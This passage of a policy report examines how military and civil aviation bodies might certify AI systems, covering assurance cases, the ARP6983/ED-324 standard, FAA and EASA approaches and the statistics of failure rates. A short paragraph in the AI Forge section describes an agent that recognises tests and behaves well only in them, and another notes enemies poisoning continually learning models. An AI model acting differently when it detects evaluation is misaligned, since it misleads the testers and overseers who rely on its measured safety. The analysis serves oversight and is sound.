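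MITRE's meetings with the Pentagon show a similar interest in speed. MITRE's *Innovation at Warfighting Speed* (2026) describes a two-day gathering in April where Pentagon leaders and companies discussed faster buying. In MITRE's *Activating the National Vision for Science* (2026), chief executive Mark Peters argued that testing and evaluation are "not barriers to adoption, they are what enable adoption at scale". MITRE earns money from testing and evaluation, but he has a point, since a commander is unlikely to rely on a system that nobody has checked.

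### The claims-based framework

The Pentagon's AI office has worked with MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to fit this approach to military procedures. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that separate offices can each approve their own part of a system and miss a danger that none of their reviews covers. For example, security testers might look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither may notice that a printed pattern in front of the camera can make the robot move dangerously.

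MITRE's solution is to bring all the evidence together in a single assurance case. The top claim is always that, within its defined scope, the system will do what it is supposed to do "without introducing unacceptable risks" at any point in its life. Developers break this into smaller claims that they can support with evidence. They can reuse safety analyses, security assessments and test reports that the Pentagon already requires, which should save time.

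MITRE's process has three phases. Developers first prepare for assurance by describing the system, defining the claims to be made about it, and deciding what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will judge it. They then establish assurance by testing the system, correcting problems and adding evidence until the stakeholders accept the assurance case. Finally, they maintain assurance by monitoring the fielded system and reassessing it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear.

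The framework sets no minimum performance or maximum risk, prescribes no test methods and assigns no roles. It defines a system as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. As with NIST's risk framework, two programme offices could therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can use the framework. No completed assurance case for a fielded weapon seems to be public.

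Reviewing these cases would also take skilled people, and the Pentagon may not have enough of them. Its office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to findings from Congress's audit agency reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### An assurance case for a target-recognition aid

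Suppose the Army wants an aid that marks possible enemy armoured vehicles in drone video. An operator accepts or rejects each marking before anyone decides to attack. The Army limits its use to daylight and open country, and decides that operators using the aid may wrongly confirm at most one civilian vehicle in 1,000.

The top claim is that, under those conditions, the aid will help operators find enemy armour without exceeding this limit or creating other unacceptable risks, for as long as the Army uses it. A short case might have five subclaims:

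| Subclaim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The aid finds at least 90% of enemy armour | Test images from 100 sites that the developer has never seen | The enemy may change its camouflage |
| It wrongly marks at most 1% of civilian vehicles | Images of civilian traffic at the same sites | Some kinds of vehicle may be missing |
| Operators reject at least 95% of wrong markings | A trial in which testers insert 400 wrong markings into video | The inserted markings may be too easy to reject |
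| Nobody can alter the model or its data unnoticed | A SAFE-AI assessment and a red-team exercise | Someone with authorised access could do it |
| The unit will notice if performance falls | A monitoring plan and a rehearsed return to an earlier version | The unit may not learn which markings were wrong |

The argument about civilians multiplies two of these figures. If the aid wrongly marks 1% of civilian vehicles and operators accept 5% of those markings, they will wrongly confirm one civilian vehicle in 2,000 (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005), which is half the Army's limit.

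This multiplication is the weakest step in the argument, because the conclusion could be false even if both measurements are accurate. If the testers inserted their wrong markings at random, most would fall on ordinary cars, which operators can easily recognise. The aid's own mistakes would fall mostly on vehicles that resemble armour, such as a tracked excavator seen from far away, and these are likely to confuse people too. If operators reject only half of these mistakes, they will wrongly confirm one civilian vehicle in 200, five times the limit.

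The Army could repair the argument by repeating the trial with mistakes the aid actually made. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 400 such mistakes would require video of about 40,000 civilian vehicles. If the image testers and the operator trial team had reported separately, the Army might never have seen the need for another trial, because neither team would have had to explain how its figure combined with the other's.

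### Confirmation bias

Safety engineers have used similar arguments, called safety cases, for decades. A notorious failure involved the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

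The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has criticised the method on similar grounds. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a case free of this bias. In the example above, a programme office eager to field the aid would have little reason to ask whether the inserted markings were too easy.

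Haddon-Cave responded by insisting that safety cases are for managing risk, not for assuming safety. Some supporters of assurance cases go further and require authors to search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why an argument might be wrong, and then to answer each one, change the system or record the remaining doubt. A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. For the target-recognition aid, that team would have a strong incentive to find the excavator problem.

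These measures should help, and test reports without an assurance case can be biased too. But the measures depend on reviewers who are free to disagree with the programme. Under Kapusta and colleagues' framework, developers set the protocols and criteria stakeholders use to express their confidence. Developers could easily, without meaning to, choose ones that their system is likely to pass. Independent operational testers would be better placed to set the criteria, if they had enough staff.

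### How much evidence is enough

Even when an assurance case presents all its evidence, an official may still be unsure whether to sign. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a way to calculate how much confidence an argument provides, based on how it divides claims into smaller ones. DARPA's ANSR programme supported the work.

Such a calculation is useful because small doubts about subclaims can add up. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the five subclaims above, and certain that the top claim is true if all five are. The chance that at least one subclaim is false is at most 5 × 5%, or 25%, so the reviewers can be at least 75% confident in the top claim. To guarantee 95%, they would need 99% confidence in every subclaim. These limits hold even if the subclaims tend to fail together. The reviewers must also add any doubt about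 the reasoning itself, such as the doubtful multiplication.

The accuracy of the result depends on reviewers' judgements, and reviewers may disagree about whether a red-team exercise justifies 90% confidence or 99%. Some earlier methods for calculating confidence gave implausible results, and their inventors had usually supported them with one worked example rather than a controlled experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby describe their own method as simple and sound, but its calculations cannot show whether the reviewers' estimates are accurate.

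Robbins and colleagues also distinguish the confidence that an argument provides from the confidence that a decision requires. Someone with authority has to set the required level, which aviation partly does through the levels of DO-178C. They say that AI needs standards of this kind, and compare its position to cybersecurity's two decades earlier. In their example, a company seeking certification for AI flight software on a drone follows DO-178C as far as it can, but needs new guidelines for the AI components.

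### Studies of assurance cases

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases make systems safer. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that engineers found them helpful for explaining safety arguments and managing safety issues among people from different disciplines. The engineers also complained about a lack of tools, poor integration with the rest of their work and a shortage of experienced staff. This supports the hope that assurance cases can help separate offices work together, but it doesn't show that they prevent accidents.

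*Safety Cases* sets out how researchers could get better evidence. They would establish what people need from a safety case, explain how the method is supposed to meet those needs, and then measure whether it does. In one possible experiment, researchers would give many teams the same AI system with the same hidden faults, ask half the teams to write an assurance case and half to use a conventional checklist, and compare how many faults each group found. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on a military AI system.

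## Is there agreement on how to certify a stochastic system?

Organisations have not yet committed to a common document on how to certify stochastic systems, whereas American and European regulators both accept DO-178C for conventional aircraft software. There is agreement on parts of the problem. Civil aviation has a common vocabulary and is close to a common process for functions whose failure would not be severe. Its regulators also want many of the same kinds of evidence. But nobody seems to have agreed on how often a learned component can be allowed to fail.

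Defence is further behind. DARPA, NIST and their partners have agreed mainly on which research problems to work on.

### AI Forge

The closest thing to a joint position from DARPA and NIST is DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university research teams published in June 2026. DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). The guide draws on a January 2026 workshop where eight frontier AI companies met the chief AI officers of more than 15 Pentagon and intelligence agencies. DARPA says they reached consensus on the research challenges. There are 15, five each on interpretability (finding out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a capable model doing what its operators intend) and resistance to attack.

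This kind of agreement commits the participants to little, because a company can agree that the risk of rare, catastrophic failures is hard to estimate and still not accept any limit on that risk. DARPA doesn't mention test agencies or airworthiness authorities among the attendees, though the "other government stakeholders" may have included some.

DARPA writes that today's benchmarks "do not credibly predict real-world performance" of AI agents, partly because they leave out the complexity of real operations. Another reason is that a capable agent can learn to recognise a test. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 1% of situations that look real. Testers would see one failure in 1,000 tests, a tenth of the rate in actual use. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

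DARPA also wants measures of robustness that are credible enough to support certification decisions, which implies that existing measures are not. CAISI helped guide this work and has published benchmark results itself, so its involvement gives the criticism some weight. But DARPA wrote the guide to attract research proposals, so it had a reason to stress what is missing.

### Expert opinion in the United States

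In June 2024, MITRE held a summit on AI assurance for more than 150 people from over 20 federal agencies. According to MITRE's summary, the speakers generally agreed that agencies should assure particular uses of AI rather than just models. They wanted assurance effort to match the risk, and expected the most consequential uses to need certification programmes. But the panels left open some of the questions a certifier would ask first, such as how to decide what to test and how to document the conditions in which a system should work.

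None of this commits the agencies. The summit's rules barred attributing remarks to speakers, and MITRE wrote the summary. The panellists also hoped for a national network of assurance laboratories in which federally funded research centres would play a critical role. MITRE, which runs six such centres, would probably benefit.

The National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, have published two studies by expert committees. The earlier one, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), concerned the Air Force. Its central question was how to achieve "sufficient confidence" in AI, a phrase that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also uses without giving a number. According to Federal News Network, the committee found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as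 its other weapons, and that other federal agencies had similar difficulties. The Pentagon has since issued Manual 5000.101, which fills only part of the gap.

The later study, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids. Its committee concluded that current learned components do not meet safety-critical standards. These components rely on statistical assumptions that underweight rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

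To show the size of the gap, the committee compared a 97.0% score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, with a common aviation requirement of one error in a billion. If both were error rates per decision, other safeguards would have to catch all but one in 30 million of the network's mistakes. The comparison is rough. The 97.0% score, from a 2019 network, counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. Its first guess was right only about 84% of the time. The aviation requirement also concerns catastrophes per flight hour, and most misclassified pictures would not cause one.

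The committee wanted engineers to design whole systems that meet the target even though the learned component does not, rather than wait for a perfect network. They could, for example, add radar or have the component report when it is unsure. The committee called for a new engineering discipline to do this. Jonathan How, a committee member from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said existing guidance had made progress but was still inadequate (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

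### The civil aviation standard

Civil aviation has gone further because its manufacturers sell the same aircraft around the world and want to certify them once. In 2019, SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI. Its members come from industry, regulators and universities.

The committee agreed first on the problem and then on vocabulary. SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews existing aerospace standards, assesses whether they suit machine learning and outlines what a new standard would need. In December 2024 the committee released SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which EUROCAE (2024) described as the first consensus taxonomy of AI for aviation. AIR6987 classifies AI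 techniques but, by design, offers no guidance, objectives or safety considerations. Two companies can therefore use "supervised learning" in the same sense and still disagree about how much testing it needs.

The committee's main project is a process standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It would fill the gap that DO-178C leaves between a high-level requirement and the code. For a network that finds runways in camera images, engineers would define its requirements and the data needed to cover its operating conditions. They would collect the data, split them into separate training and test sets, train the network and check it against its requirements. They would then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion had not changed its performance. After that, the ordinary software and hardware standards would apply.

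An inspector could then trace a trained network back to its data, and the data back to a description of the operating conditions. But the inspector still could not trace an individual weight to a requirement, or know that the description covered everything important.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only supervised learning that takes place before release, and only functions up to level C. It excludes models that adapt in service. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is studying separately. The table shows what the level C limit means, using the 3/n rule and the failure rates that regulators usually associate with each level for large transport aircraft.

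| Level | Worst effect of failure | Usual limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed to show it | In the first edition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | No |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | No |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Yes |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Yes |

The agreement extends roughly as far as testing is practical. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying day and night would log 300,000 hours in about four months, but would need 34 years to log 30 million. The committee describes the limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology, and does not give testing time as its reason. The failure rates apply to a whole function, not to its software alone, so the learned component of a level B function with a good backup might not need to be as reliable as the table suggests.

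Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. An earlier version of EUROCAE's web page for the committee gave a target date of December 2025, and by August 2025 the target was June 2026. The current page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft, with publication due on 31 December 2026. A report on how the standard would need to change for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

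The title has also become more modest. The original wording, "process standard for development and certification approval", changed to "guidelines" in 2025 and has since changed to "considerations", although EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still used the original title. A softer title may not mean softer contents, but it is consistent with the committee having difficulty agreeing.

Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, told fellow safety engineers that the committee hoped civil regulators would endorse the document as an acceptable way to comply with their rules. Until they do, a manufacturer could follow every step of the published document and still have to negotiate approval.

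### The American and European regulators

The regulators are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both take part in the committee's work, but they approach AI differently. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* describes the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for three aerospace companies (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins) that would save money if the regulators agreed.

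| | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Individual projects | General rules, then rules for each area of aviation |
| Main documents | Roadmap, 2024 | Proposed rules, November 2025; concept paper, June 2026 |
| Criticality at first | Low, such as level D | Level C at most |
| Learning in service | Not in the first approvals | Not permitted in certified environments |
| Emphasis | Measurements of the finished model | Data, training and explanations, as well as performance |

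EASA's proposed rules cover AI that assists people or works with them. They apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning and generative AI later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a planned second proposal to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan (2026), *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

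EASA's guidance extends beyond its current rules. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that discusses reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no person present. EASA describes the paper as exploratory, so a manufacturer cannot treat it as permission.

The FAA's roadmap contains principles instead of detailed requirements. One is to use existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate. Another is to distinguish "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA plans to start with fixed models in less critical roles and then move to more critical ones.

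The FAA has already agreed on a way to approve one neural network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The agreement shows that those rules can accommodate a learned component, but the function is only level D, and bad advice would normally waste some fuel. Bezzecchi and colleagues' account also comes partly from the applicant, because one of them, Cofer, works for Collins.

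The two regulators disagree most clearly about evidence. The FAA worries that ED-324 focuses on how engineers develop a model and not enough on the finished model. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for the finished model's precision, behaviour, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small changes and coverage of possible inputs, and to show that the model meets them. For the runway network, this might mean showing with 95% confidence that its average position error is below two metres, and that a slightly darker picture shifts its position estimate by no more than ten centimetres.

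EASA also wants performance figures, but asks for more evidence about the learning process and for explanations that engineers and pilots can understand. Its main complaint about ED-324 is that the standard may arrive too late to support the new European rules. Software specialists had a similar disagreement over DO-178B, about whether a disciplined process could replace a measured failure rate. The FAA has a reasonable case for more measurement this time, because a learned component lacks the chain of requirements that gave inspectors another reason to trust conventional software.

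Neither regulator has set a general error rate for learned components. In a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE write that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", but each project must derive its thresholds from its own safety assessment. The same presentation describes a deployed model as either correct or incorrect, like other software. The two statements are compatible only if "correct" means the model makes no more errors than its requirement allows.

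The military services could adopt ED-324 voluntarily, as they already do with DO-178C, but it would not cover much of what makes combat difficult. *Towards a Regulatory Framework*, a study of military avionics, lists evasive manoeuvres, target identification and weapon integration among the factors that may require a different approach. An uncrewed combat aircraft also cannot hand control back to a pilot when its AI's confidence is low, as a civil aircraft usually can.

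### Proof or statistical testing

Some researchers think that safety-critical AI should come with proofs. Benjamin Grosof built this idea into DARPA's CLARA programme. New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* recommends spending $1.5 billion over five years on safety-critical systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Their best argument is that testing cannot cover the failures that matter most. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take an impossible amount of testing, while a proof that a vehicle always obeys a rule does not depend on a test record.

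The FAA's list of characteristics suggests a statistical approach instead. Statistics can address the actual task, since engineers can measure how often a network misses a runway even though they have no specification from which to prove that it never will. The National Academies' 2025 committee also thought that verification methods do not yet scale well enough, and wanted research into other approaches as well as larger proofs.

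EASA has tried to get something from both. It asks applicants for "generalisation bounds", which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model can perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The simplest version treats training as a choice among N possible networks. To ensure with 95% confidence that the chosen network's true error rate is no more than ε above its error rate in training, engineers need

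n = (ln N + ln 20)/(2ε²)

independent training examples. A modest network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. For ε = 0.01, it needs about 111 billion examples. If engineers instead test the finished network on fresh data, N is 1 and the same formula requires only about 15,000, because they no longer have to allow for all the networks they might have chosen. Researchers have found tighter bounds than this one, but an applicant with a good independent test set will usually learn more from it. EASA has funded research on practical ways to meet the requirement.

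A proof about a system with a camera depends on how often the camera's network is wrong, which only testing can show. But statistics alone cannot justify a level A or B function. The remaining disagreement is over whether to allow learned components in those functions once engineers have surrounded them with proved safeguards. No regulator has yet agreed to do so in general.

### An absolute failure rate or a comparison with people

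Frueh reports that George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' 2025 committee, wants safety-critical systems to fail only about once in a billion times, whereas he says machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97%. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, similarly insists in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that AI on board an aircraft must meet the same standards as any other system.

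An absolute requirement protects people who did not choose the risk, and it stays the same even if humans perform badly. But it may keep out a system that would save lives. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued in 2017 that allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver would probably save more lives over time than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Colonel James Valpiani made a related point about the Air Force's AI dogfights, noting that human pilots have collided dozens of times.

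A comparison is also easier to test when people often make mistakes. Suppose soldiers looking at drone video wrongly identify one civilian vehicle in 200 as enemy armour. By the 3/n rule, a recognition aid would have to classify 600 civilian vehicles without an error to show that it does no worse. The test becomes much longer when people rarely fail. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a self-driving car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe.

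The best reply to Kalra and Groves, at least for military use, is that two systems with the same average performance can fail very differently. Vehicles running the same network share the same weaknesses, which an enemy could exploit in all of them at once, whereas human drivers' weaknesses vary. Thomas Dietterich, another member of Pappas's committee, says that machine-learning researchers have mostly looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers care about the worst case.

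For weapons, human performance still seems a more useful benchmark than a one-in-a-billion failure rate, because militaries already tolerate much higher rates of human error in war. But the Pentagon would have to put soldiers through the same trials as the machine and record their mistakes, including any it might prefer not to publish. It would also need a separate limit on failures that could affect a whole fleet at once.

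### Approval once or approval again and again

Official positions contradict each other most sharply on learning in service. EASA does not permit it in certified environments, the FAA excludes it from its first approvals, and the first edition of ED-324 will not cover it. DARPA, in contrast, says in the AI Forge guide that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks.

DARPA argues that periodic retraining is often too slow for war, where an opponent may change its camouflage or jamming every week. A frozen model may then become increasingly inaccurate while still fully certified. DARPA accepts that continual learning creates serious weaknesses, since an enemy can gradually corrupt the model through the incoming data, and it wants researchers to solve that problem.

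Civil regulators can reply that they would not know what they had approved, because the tests would have been run on an earlier version. Airliners also don't face opponents who change tactics every week, so civil aviation loses little by waiting for a new version.

Dietterich describes a compromise in which people and software watch for situations that are new to the system, collect data on them, retrain the model and validate it again before release. EASA would allow this if the manufacturer controls and documents each change. Speakers at MITRE's summit also expected periodic re-evaluation.

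Whether this is fast enough for war depends mostly on the required failure rate. If a model is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, 100 vehicles running continuously can test a new version in 30 hours, which makes weekly updates possible. If it is allowed to fail only once in 100,000 hours, the same test takes 125 days, and the opponent will have changed its camouflage many times by then.

Engineers can sometimes shorten the test by running the old and new versions on the same recordings. If the two give different answers on 0.2% of inputs, the new version's error rate can be at most 0.2 percentage points higher than the old one's. Nobody has to mark the answers, so the comparison can use millions of recordings. But the result applies only to inputs like those recorded, so engineers learn little about how the new version handles the new camouflage, which was the reason for retraining. A margin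 of 0.2 points is also far too large if the requirement is one failure in a million.

### Language models in safety-critical functions

The National Academies' 2025 committee judged that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models, currently fall short of safety standards. It noted that they invent facts and tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Their size also makes it "virtually impossible" to explain their outputs or trace them to a cause. The European Cockpit Association goes further and considers any black box unsuitable for safety-critical use. Anthropic, an AI supplier, has also said that today's AI is not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

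The committee worked from the field as it stood at the end of 2024, and models have improved greatly since. This weakens the complaint about invented facts more than the one about tracing, because a more capable model is not necessarily easier to inspect.

However, the committee itself thought these models' versatility could be an advantage where conditions vary. A language model might cope with an emergency that no checklist covers, which is when a conventional system is least useful. DARPA seems to share some of this optimism. Through AI Forge, it gives researchers access to frontier models, and it treats certification as a problem to solve rather than a reason to keep the models out of life-or-death systems. The sceptics can reply that an emergency is also when a confident wrong answer does the most harm and the crew has the least time to check it.

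There is more agreement about using language models to help build safety-critical systems. The committee noted that the models are effective at translating ordinary language into formal specifications. An engineer might write that a vehicle must not exceed 5 kilometres per hour within 2 metres of a person, and have a model turn this into a formula that a verification tool can use. The approach that EASA (2026) set out for Asian and Pacific regulators would suit this case. Under that approach, a tool may not need approval if people fully and independently check its output, but if they rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs approval to a level that matches the risk.

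Checking one formula takes a minute and matters because a mistranslation could lead to a valid proof of the wrong rule. Checking 5,000 takes far longer, and EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much. Relying on such checks is harder in combat. If a language model tells an air-defence crew which of 40 radar tracks is an airliner, the crew may have only seconds to decide and no independent way to check the answer, so the model itself would need approval. Neither EASA's proposed rules nor the FAA's roadmap yet explains how a language model could be approved.
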